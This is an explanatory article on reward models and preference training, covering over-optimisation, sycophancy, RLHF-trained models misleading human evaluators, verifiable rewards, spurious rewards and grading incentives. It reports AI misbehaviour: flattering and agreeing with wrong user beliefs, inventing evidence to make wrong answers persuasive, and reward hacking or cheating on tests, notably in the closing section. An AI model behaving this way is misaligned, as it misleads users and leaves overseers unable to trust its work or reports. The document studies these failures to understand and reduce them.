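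The paper acknowledges that its experiment leaves out part of the problem. The gold judge was itself a learned model, so any mistake it had learned from InstructGPT's labellers counted as quality. Proxies similar in design to the gold judge may also copy it more easily than they could copy people.

### KL limits and more comparisons

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a stronger KL penalty didn't raise the gold score that the language model reached at a given KL divergence. It only made training settle at a smaller divergence, much like stopping early, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. On this evidence, a penalty can keep the gold score from falling after it peaks, but it can't make the peak higher. Developers also need an independent measure of quality to know where the peak is.

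Training the proxy on more comparisons raises the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but going through the same comparisons four times made no difference.

The benefit shrinks quickly, however. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved an upper limit on the gain in true quality from M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K:

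gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality among possible answers, and p is the share of those answers that suit a given prompt. The term with M comes from counting the answers compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The comparisons carry no information about any other answer, so the best possible choice is the best of those 2pM. The best of N draws from a normal distribution is at most about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the average. If pM is 1,000, the limit is 3.9 standard deviations. A thousand times as many comparisons raise it only to 5.4.

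The formula also suggests that the KL limit, K, should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller K leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, while a larger one mostly lets the model exploit more of the proxy's errors.

The proof assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of all the others, so a comparison gives no information about similar answers. Real reward models depend on generalising from one answer to similar ones, which makes the experiments more important than the proof. The gold judge was a reward model with 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. As the number of comparisons, M, rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak gain from best-of-n fitted a straight line in √ln M far better than one in M or √M, though for the smallest proxy ln M fitted about equally well. Over that range √ln M rises only from 2.5 to 3.6. Aouad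 and colleagues have not yet tested the law on human preferences.

### Fresh comparisons

More data of the original kind may not cover what the language model writes after training. Developers can instead collect comparisons of its current outputs, retrain the reward model on them and continue. Gao and colleagues used their curve for reinforcement learning to predict the effect of dividing the distance d into k equal rounds:

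R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

With α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 2, the gain is 1.31 in one round, 2.00 in two and 2.69 in four. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds 0.69, so each extra round adds less than the one before. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also describes retraining as slowing over-optimisation with diminishing gains.

These figures are calculated, not measured, and they assume that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances can be added together. The formula also leaves α unchanged, so fresh comparisons would not remove the loss from random noise.

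A reward model can also learn the wrong thing from its first set of comparisons. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Over-optimised answers produce a recognisably different pattern of activity inside the language model, so the paper proposes a reward model that also takes in this activity and adapts as it changes during training.

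### Disagreement among reward models

If reward models were accurate, those trained for the same purpose would largely agree. Christian and colleagues tested this with ten public reward models, nine of which ranked in the top twenty on the RewardBench benchmark in January 2025. They asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer, about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens depending on the model.

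Two models from the same developer ranked words very differently. One put "love" and "wonder" near the top and slurs and words for violence at the bottom. The other put "freedom" first and mostly fragments of computer code at the bottom. Both gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals". The researchers suspect that these words appear disproportionately in answers that labellers rejected as unsafe, so the models learned to penalise the words themselves.

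Reward models are trained mainly on full answers, so scoring a single token is an odd task for them. A more natural test used more than 7,000 people, things and concepts that visitors to a website had ranked by choosing between pairs. Its measure of agreement was Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average was 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and the visitors. If there are no ties, two reward models agree on about 78% of pairs, and a reward model and the visitors on about 65%, where chance is 50%. The visitors ranked "Universe" first, while the reward models put it around 320th on average.

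Those visitors weren't a representative sample, and they saw pictures with the names, so some of the gap between people and models may come from the human data rather than the models. The disagreement among the reward models is harder to explain this way. Models with similar positions on RewardBench ranked tokens more similarly, but the base model each was built from also made a difference. Evidently, reward models that rank well on a benchmark can still differ a lot on outputs the benchmark doesn't contain.

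Disagreement among reward models can reveal unreliable scores. An ensemble combines several reward models, for instance by averaging their scores. In the earlier example with equal variances, half of the proxy's apparent gain was real. Averaging four proxies with independent noise would raise that share to 80%. A more cautious ensemble uses the lowest score, so an answer can't score well just because one model overrates it.

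Neither method removes errors that all the models share. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, which found, according to its title, that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Christian and colleagues found one such error. On each of three versions of their question, at least seven of the ten models tended to score common words higher.

### Length and agreement

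Some errors start with the labellers. Stiennon and colleagues' reward model was biased towards longer summaries, and Gao and colleagues mention seeing trained models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. Christian and colleagues report that earlier studies had varying success in countering this bias by balancing the comparisons so that the longer answer doesn't usually win, and that a length bias tends to appear even with balanced data.

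Agreement with the user is a more serious bias, because it can conflict with the truth. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model seeking approval in unwanted ways, such as by confirming a mistaken belief. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with Llama 2 affected most and GPT-4 least.

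To find out whether human preferences were a cause, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's published human comparisons. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. A simple statistical model predicted people's choices from these features with 71% accuracy, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. People also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by more than about six percentage points.

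A preference for agreement only six points above even is enough to matter after training. Suppose that, all else equal, people prefer the answer that agrees with the user 56% of the time. The reward gap is then ln(0.56/0.44), or 0.24. With a KL penalty weight of 0.1, the reweighting formula for RLHF multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^2.4, or about 11. A model that agreed with users half the time before training would then agree 92% of the time.

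In practice, reward models also favour other features that counteract sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues optimised answers against the reward model that Anthropic had used for Claude 2, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They also tried adding a request for truthful answers to the conversation that the reward model scores. Best-of-n sampling with this version gave more truthful answers than with the original, so the reward model had learned something about truth that its ordinary scores did not fully reflect.

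*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) narrows the claim about human feedback. Across three preference datasets, it found that preferred answers were only somewhat more validating than rejected ones, that many pairs were tied, and that the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Preference data may therefore encourage flattery on some subjects but not others.

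Sycophancy has persisted since the assistants of 2023. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports measurements from 2025 on seven model families, in which a user simply stating a wrong opinion led the models to agree 64% of the time on average.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because of this problem. The company finished releasing the update, a new version of its GPT-4o model, on 25 April 2025. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

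OpenAI published two accounts within a week. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It mentions users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings only as a normal part of training.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on those ratings, alongside changes to the model's use of memory and newer data. Each change had seemed beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

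Changes that are harmless on their own can add up in this way. Suppose the main signal favours an honest answer over a flattering one by 1 point, and each of two new signals favours the flattering one by 0.6. The honest answer still leads by 0.4 if only one new signal is added, but if both are added, the flattering one leads by 0.2 and training moves towards it. OpenAI gave no figures for its own signals and called its explanation an early assessment, so it is uncertain how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

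The checks before release failed for a related reason. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and went with the users' response. A trial that measures whether users like a model can't easily detect sycophancy, because sycophancy can make users like the model more.

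OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials look good, and give more weight to testers' impressions. It did not report how much these changes helped.

### Wrong answers that convince

Users can notice flattery, as they did with GPT-4o, but persuasive wrong answers are harder to notice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a model's wrong answers more persuasive without anyone intending it.

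In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers trained the model separately against a general reward model, based on preferences from the public website Chatbot Arena, and one built for this task. In the other task, the model wrote programs and earned a reward if a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward imitated human checking, since people in a pilot study usually tried only two or three simple tests.

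The researchers then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge the outputs, with bonuses for accuracy. The readers had three minutes per answer, and the students had ten minutes per program. The table's last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' errors | Wrong answers accepted |
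|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 41% → 48% | 47% → 70% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 43% → 59% | 41% → 65% |
| Programming, simple tests | +14.3 points | 31% → 46% | +18.3 points |

The share of correct outputs hardly changed, so the extra approval came mostly from persuasion. With the task-specific reward model, readers were wrong more often than chance. The model had learned to invent or select evidence and to build consistent arguments for false answers. Programs written after training were harder to read, and more of the wrong ones passed the evaluators' tests.

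The models had only seven billion parameters, and the time limits made judging answers hard even before RLHF, when the evaluators were wrong more than 40% of the time. A stronger model might have gained approval more easily with correct answers. But professional raters also work quickly, and stronger models are used for tasks that are harder to check.

Wen and colleagues tried one technical remedy, a classifier that uses a model's internal activity to detect flawed programs. It had been almost perfect (an AUROC of 0.993) on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write such programs, but it did no better than chance on the errors that RLHF had produced.

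They therefore call for better help for human evaluators, and Sharma and colleagues also call for methods that don't rely on unaided, non-expert ratings. One form of help is a critic, a second model that points out possible errors, so that the evaluator can check specific objections instead of searching a long passage in three minutes. But if developers train the critic to win the approval of the same hurried evaluators, training will also reward it for sounding convincing.

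### Loss of variety

Preference training also tends to make a model's outputs more alike. A labeller who compares two stories can't see that the model would tell nearly the same story to everyone else, so ordinary comparisons don't penalise sameness.

A slight preference for familiar text makes the effect stronger. Suppose a model can begin a story in three equally good ways, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and that the reward includes a small bonus of 0.2 times the logarithm of each opening's probability. The first opening then beats the second in only 53% of comparisons. With a KL penalty weight of 0.1, the reweighting formula raises each probability to the third power before rescaling:

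| Opening | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 88.5% |
| Second | 30% | 11.1% |
| Third | 10% | 0.4% |

Errors in the reward model can have a similar effect without any such bonus. If three openings are equally good and equally probable but the reward model scores one 0.2 points too high, training raises that opening's share from 33% to 79%.

There is some evidence that reward models favour familiar words. Christian and colleagues found that common words score higher, which could partly be because positive words are common in English. After they adjusted for how positive each word was, common words still scored significantly higher in two to eight of the ten models, depending on the question. They suspect the bias comes from the base models and suggest it may contribute to the generic style of many assistants. They did not test whether human raters share it.

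*LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) reports the finding in its title. Training on preferences is only one possible cause, because sampling settings that exclude improbable words also make text more predictable.

More varied sampling can restore some of the variety that training removed, but it also weakens the model's preference for good openings over bad ones. In the example with three openings, dividing the logarithms of the trained model's probabilities by 3, as a temperature of 3 would, brings back exactly 60%, 30% and 10%. However, an opening that scores 0.3 points higher on quality than an equally familiar one goes from being 20 times as probable as the other to only 2.7 times. Real software applies temperature to each token rather than to whole openings, which adds the risk of an absurd word in the middle of a good sentence.

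Weakening the reward by raising the KL penalty weight to 0.3 has the same drawback in this example, as the better opening is again 2.7 times as probable as its rival. But it restores less variety, leaving the three openings at about 73%, 23% and 4%, because the reward still includes the bonus for familiar text.

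## What can tests, rubrics and readers' reactions add?

Tests can identify a model's correct answers without a learned judge, but only on tasks with a checkable result. Rubrics extend grading to essays and advice, but a language model has to apply them, so the grading again depends on a judge that can be wrong. Readers' reactions are available for almost anything people read, but they reflect popularity as well as quality.

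### How a group of answers becomes an update

A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as a comparison with a known answer, a software test or a proof checker. The Chinese company DeepSeek used such rewards to train R1-Zero, the experimental model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), directly from a base model with 671 billion parameters. Software checked the model's answers to mathematics problems against the known answers and ran the programs the model wrote on test cases. A second reward, with equal weight, checked only that the model marked off its reasoning in the required format.

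DeepSeek used an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes 16 answers at temperature 1. Each answer then gets an advantage, which compares its reward r with those of the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose all 16 answers follow the format and four are right. The format reward cancels because every answer gets it, so right answers count as 1 and wrong ones as 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, which gives each right answer an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

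Training then treats each answer as text to predict, but multiplies the update by the advantage. For a token the model had given a probability of 0.5, base training would raise the token's score by 0.5. With the advantage applied, the score rises by 0.87 if the token is in a right answer and falls by 0.29 if it is in a wrong one.

| Right answers out of 16 | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
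|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 0 or 16 | no update | no update |

Training strongly reinforces a rare success, but the model learns nothing from a group with no successes. If the model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, 85% of groups of 16 attempts will contain no right answer.

Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero wrote more than five million answers. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. People had to supply questions with known answers, but not examples of the reasoning. But the training did not reward readable reasoning, and R1-Zero's was hard to follow and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

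### Errors in the checkers

Automatic checks make mistakes too. Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of them in *Checking the Checkers*. Programs that compare an answer with a known correct answer mostly fail by rejecting right answers in an unexpected form, such as 0.5 instead of 1/2. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers these programs accepted were right, but they accepted only 86 to 93% of the right answers. On general science questions, they accepted 35 to 58% of the right answers.

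Software tests tend to accept incorrect programs, because a program can pass a few test cases and fail on others. When researchers expanded one benchmark's tests 80-fold, measured success fell by up to 19 to 29%. A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem.

The effect of a checker's random errors depends on J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, where ρ⁺ is the share of wrong answers it accepts and ρ⁻ is the share of right answers it rejects. On one mathematics test, a language model used as a checker accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. If an accepted answer earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one earns 0, wrong answers average 0.336 and right ones 0.838. Subtracting the group's mean reward lowers both by the same amount, so the gap between them stays at 0.502, about half of what a perfect checker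 would give. A rule-based checker on the same test rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its J was 0.896.

Random errors in the rewards mostly slow learning down. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 5% to 72%, compared with 76% without the errors. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%, even though J was still positive, which in theory should only have slowed learning.

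### New ability or better selection?

Researchers disagree about whether training on tests gives a model new ability or makes it choose better among answers it could already write. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after such training using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

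Suppose a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time. Training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero.

| Model | Average success, one attempt | Average success, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 6% | 96% |
| Trained | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this reversal on all their benchmarks, with base models catching up after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva problem set, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 very hard GSM8K questions it had answered correctly, and for 24 of them they found at least one solution with sound reasoning. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, did let models solve problems that their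 base models could not.

This is good evidence about the models tested, but it doesn't prove that tests can never add ability. Each update changes what the model is likely to write next, so later training can build on solutions that used to be rare. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims to give models abilities their base versions lack with a curriculum, which controls the order and difficulty of the training tasks. Starting with easier tasks would mean more groups contain a success, which would help for the reason shown in the GRPO table.

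Selection also greatly helps a user who sees only one answer. In the example, training raises that user's chance of getting a right answer from 6% to 45%. The base model has a 96% chance of producing at least one right answer in 128 attempts, but this is useful only to someone who can check all 128.

The answers a base model can write may partly reflect feedback used to train earlier models. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the web pages in its base model's corpus included a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models.

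### Gains from random rewards

If tests mostly select among abilities a model already has, a much poorer signal might work nearly as well. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on several such signals in *Spurious Rewards*. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems.

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
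|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own majority answer | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer the model often gave | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss contain no information about quality, so they can't have taught the model mathematics. Shao and colleagues trace their effect to clipping, a part of GRPO that stops an update once a token's probability has moved too far from its earlier value. With a limit of 20% either way, a token with a probability of 0.9 reaches the lower limit at 0.72 but can never reach the upper one, which would exceed 1. A token with a probability of 0.02 can reach both limits, at 0.016 and 0.024. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model already does often.

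Qwen2.5-Math often reasoned by writing Python code that it didn't run. The share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90% during training with the uninformative rewards. Before training, 60.9% of answers with code were right, compared with 28.0% of those without. At those rates, using code in every answer would raise accuracy by 11.5 points, so the increase in code use can't explain the whole gain of 21.4 points.

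The low starting score may account for much of the remaining gain. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several papers of this kind underestimated how well their models did before training. Graphcore's *Spurious Rewards*, a short review of the work, gives a starting score of 64.3% instead of 49.4%. If the final scores stand, the gain from rewarding answers by coin toss shrinks to 6.5 points and the gain from rewarding right answers to 14.2, so the two are no longer close.

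Another explanation is the leaked test data that Wen and colleagues blamed for Qwen's gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the result and reached the same conclusion. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also argues that such rewards activate memorised answers. The original results partly support this explanation. On AIME 2025, whose problems postdate the models' training data, rewards for anything other than the right answer changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, clearly less than rewards for right answers did.

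Random rewards later improved a model from a different family, and memorised Qwen problems can't explain that result. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) took a partly trained version of OLMo 2 and trained it further on prompts that consisted of an instruction to solve a mathematics problem followed by random tokens. With random rewards, its accuracy rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The prompts contained no problems to learn from, so the training probably made an existing behaviour more usable. In the original study, fully trained OLMo 2 and Llama models gained little or got worse.

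*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) offers another explanation, that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's outputs are. These papers disagree about whether the rewards brought out a habit, a format or remembered answers, but none of their explanations requires the model to have learned new mathematics. Shao and colleagues concluded in their 2026 revision that large gains on Qwen need not reflect a real improvement in ability, and advise testing any new reward on several model families.

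### Scoring each step

A final-answer reward gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If a ten-step solution goes wrong at step seven, training makes the first six steps less likely too. If two mistakes cancel out, training reinforces both. The hand-checked solutions in Yue and colleagues' study show that this second problem occurs in practice. The trained model reached the right answer to six hard AIME questions, but only four of them had at least one solution with sound reasoning.

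A process reward model scores each step separately. It learns from solutions in which people or software have marked the steps as right or wrong, and it can be applied to any task that divides into steps. In the ten-step example, it could reward the first six steps and penalise the seventh, so the language model would learn something even from a group with no right answer.

A developer also has to combine the step scores to compare whole solutions. Multiplying ten scores of 0.95 gives 0.60, while taking the lowest gives 0.95. Multiplication penalises long solutions, and the minimum depends only on the weakest step.

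Step labels cost more than final answers and are less reliable. Gupta and Joshi report that about 20% of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, a large collection of step labels. They also report that when researchers rephrased the solutions of a model trained against a process reward model, 43% of its gain in reward disappeared, so the grader had evidently rewarded wording as well as logic. In another study, a small model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71% to 31% after training on a process reward model's scores. DeepSeek avoided learned graders for both reasoning steps and final answers because it had seen models exploit them during long training.

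*Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes training a model step by step on experts' solutions to problems it never answers correctly. Someone has to supply those solutions, which is the main work that final-answer rewards avoid.

### From a rubric to a number

Most writing has no known answer to compare it with, so developers can write down what a good answer should do and have an LLM judge apply those criteria. Suppose a rubric for medical advice gives three points for explaining when to see a doctor, two for naming the likely cause and one for plain language. An answer that meets the first and last criteria earns four points out of six, or 0.67, and training can use this score like a test result. A broader written principle, such as "prefer the more honest answer", works better for comparing two answers.

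In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, Zhang and colleagues averaged GPT-5.4's grades for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, then divided by 9 to get a reward for quality. Grades of 8, 6 and 7, for example, gave 0.78. They left complexity and verbosity out of this reward because more of either isn't always better.

GPT-5.4 chose the trained model's answers over the base model's in 59%, 52% and 58% of comparisons on three collections of requests, but quality grades rose by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers report that gains in quality persisted under judges they had not used in training, but no people graded the answers.

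DeepSeek's experience is similar. It trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers for which its own model, DeepSeek-V3, had picked a clear winner. The last stage of training R1 used this reward model alongside automatic checks. R1's score rose from 62 to 88 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 76 to 92 on ArenaHard, while its gains in mathematics were small. LLM judges also grade both benchmarks, so the results are mainly evidence that other judges shared DeepSeek-V3's preferences. DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

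Judges often favour an answer because of its position or length. DeepSeek therefore ran each comparison four times, choosing the order at random each time, and balanced the lengths of winning and losing answers across the collection. Random ordering covers both orders for 87.5% of pairs, whereas using each order twice would cover both for every pair.

Other errors are harder to balance out. Gupta and Joshi found that LLM judges tend to accept wrong answers, though some tend to reject correct ones. Nine leading judges made such similar mistakes that their combined votes were equivalent to about two independent ones. Without a reference answer, one judge caught 68% of errors by weak models but only 17% by strong ones. Rubrics add another risk, because a bad answer can meet every criterion if the rubric is badly written.

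The case for LLM judges is that people are also inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which strong LLM judges agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another. Judging by rubric requires writing good criteria and making one or more model calls per answer, and it can be applied to nearly any task that someone can describe.

### Rewards from ordinary text

Unlabelled text can also supply the answers to a test, because every passage shows which word came next. In reinforcement pre-training, which Dong and colleagues introduced in 2025, the model writes some reasoning and then predicts the next token. If the prediction matches the text, the model receives a reward, which reinforces the reasoning behind the prediction.

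Ordinary next-token training adjusts the probabilities of the next token without any reasoning step. Reinforcement pre-training instead rewards the model's reasoning when it leads to the right token. He et al. classify this reward as external because the text determines the right answer, regardless of what the model predicts.

The two methods also treat uncertainty differently. *BOW* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a passage about Mary, who works in a hospital and deals with patients and other medical staff, that ends with "Mary is a". Suppose writers continue with "nurse" 60% of the time and "doctor" 40%. Log-likelihood is highest when the model gives the two words those probabilities. A reward for exact matches is highest when the model always chooses "nurse", which earns 0.60 on average, compared with 0.52 for choosing each word as often as writers do. The model may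 then learn to write reasoning that presents "nurse" as the only possible answer.

To test this, Shen and colleagues trained two instruction-tuned models, Qwen and Llama, on about 45,000 words from stories. When rewarded for exact matches, both models scored below their original versions on all ten reasoning benchmarks. Ordinary prediction training on the same words usually lowered scores even more. In their own method, the model describes the range of plausible next words, a second model reads only that description, and the reward is the probability the second model gives to the real word. With an added penalty for narrowing the range too far, Qwen beat its original version on seven benchmarks and Llama on five. The experiment is small and starts from models already trained as assistants, so it provides little evidence about using such rewards at the scale of base training.

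A related method, RLP, rewards reasoning by how much it raises the log-probability of the real next word. If reasoning raises the probability of "broke" from 0.5 to 0.8, the reward is ln(0.8/0.5), or about 0.47. Unlike an exact-match reward, this gives credit for partial improvements.

These methods need no labels, but the model must write a whole passage of reasoning to get feedback on one prediction. Like base training, they also measure success by what people wrote, including their misconceptions.

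### Votes, edits and citations

People also react to writing without being hired to grade it, such as when they vote for stories, revise drafts or cite papers. Developers can turn these reactions into comparisons and train a reward model on them, much as they do with labellers' choices. Such data could cover prose and research ideas that no test can check.

A text's vote total depends on how many people read it as well as how much they liked it. Suppose 10,000 people read one story and 3% vote for it, while 500 people read another and 10% vote for it. The first story gets 300 votes and the second gets 50, so a judge trained on totals would score the first higher even though a smaller share of its readers voted for it. Dividing by the number of readers helps only if the two stories attracted similar readers.

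Citation counts favour older papers and papers in larger fields. Comparing papers from the same field and year removes those advantages but leaves the influence of fashion and the authors' reputations. A paper that many others cite to refute it also looks successful. New research ideas take years to accumulate citations.

Edits come closer than votes to measuring merit. The draft and the revision have the same topic and author, so popularity can't explain why the editor preferred the revision. But edits reflect a particular editor's taste and mainly reveal faults that an editor can fix, such as a clumsy sentence rather than a dull idea. Skilled editing also costs much more than a vote.

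Predicting new votes accurately shows only that a judge has learned what attracts votes. To find out whether it has learned to recognize merit, researchers need evidence that the original readers didn't have, such as whether a result was later replicated, or ratings from experts who can't see a story's votes. OpenAI's trouble with thumbs-up ratings in 2025 is a reason to check this before training on reactions.

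### Grading that rewards guessing

A test can encourage falsehoods even when its answer key is perfect. Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way, and the other gives only partial credit for admitting ignorance.

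They propose taking points off for wrong answers and stating a confidence threshold t in the question. A right answer still earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If an answer has probability p of being right, its average score is:

p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The table shows what happens with an answer that is 80% likely to be right.

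| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score at 80% | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 | "I don't know" |

(The paper gives the cost at 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

The same rule changes what GRPO reinforces. Suppose a group contains four right answers, ten wrong answers and two responses of "I don't know". Under right-or-wrong grading, "I don't know" has the same advantage as a wrong answer, −0.58, so training makes it less likely. If wrong answers lose 3 points, the group's mean score falls to −1.625 and the advantage of "I don't know" rises to +0.90. Right answers still have the highest advantage, +1.46. If the group instead had 13 right answers, one wrong answer and two responses of "I don't know", the mean would be 0.625 and training would again make "I don't know" less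 likely.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of threshold is somewhat arbitrary, because the harm done by a wrong answer depends on who uses it and for what. They want the instructions to state the threshold so that a single model can adapt to different ones. They also want the main benchmarks changed in this way, because an extra test for hallucinations would have little influence while those benchmarks still rewarded guessing.

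### Rewards for stated confidence

A reward can also score how sure the model says it is. RLCR, which Damani and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), has the model state a probability q that its answer is right. It then subtracts the squared error, the quantity behind the Brier score, from the usual reward:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer is right 70% of the time, stating 100% confidence earns 0.40 on average, stating 50% earns 0.45 and stating 70% earns 0.49. The model always does best by stating the true probability p, which earns p² on average. Since p² grows with p, the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

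RLCR needs known answers, like any verifiable reward. Zhang and colleagues adapted it to open-ended writing by training a model to predict an LLM judge's grades. On their two hardest benchmarks, this raised the score for accurate predictions by only about 0.03 and 0.04, so the trained model may still have done little better than a constant guess.

### When models learn to pass the test

Random mistakes in a checker do much less harm than mistakes a model can learn to exploit. Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled experiment in which an exploitable error cut accuracy on arithmetic tasks from 85.6% to 0.6%. The model did not exploit an error that brought a reward only half the time. In another experiment, five of ten training runs against an LLM judge collapsed.

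Stricter tests help, but they are difficult to write. When language models wrote tests for software repairs, 61.9% of the tests were defective and rejected the reference solution. Weak tests don't always make the trained model worse, though. In one study, they inflated the training reward by about eight points while barely changing the model's accuracy on separate tests.

Gaming can also make a finished model hard to measure. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated. Counting them as failures may overlook tasks the model could have done honestly, while counting them as successes credits it with work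 it didn't do.
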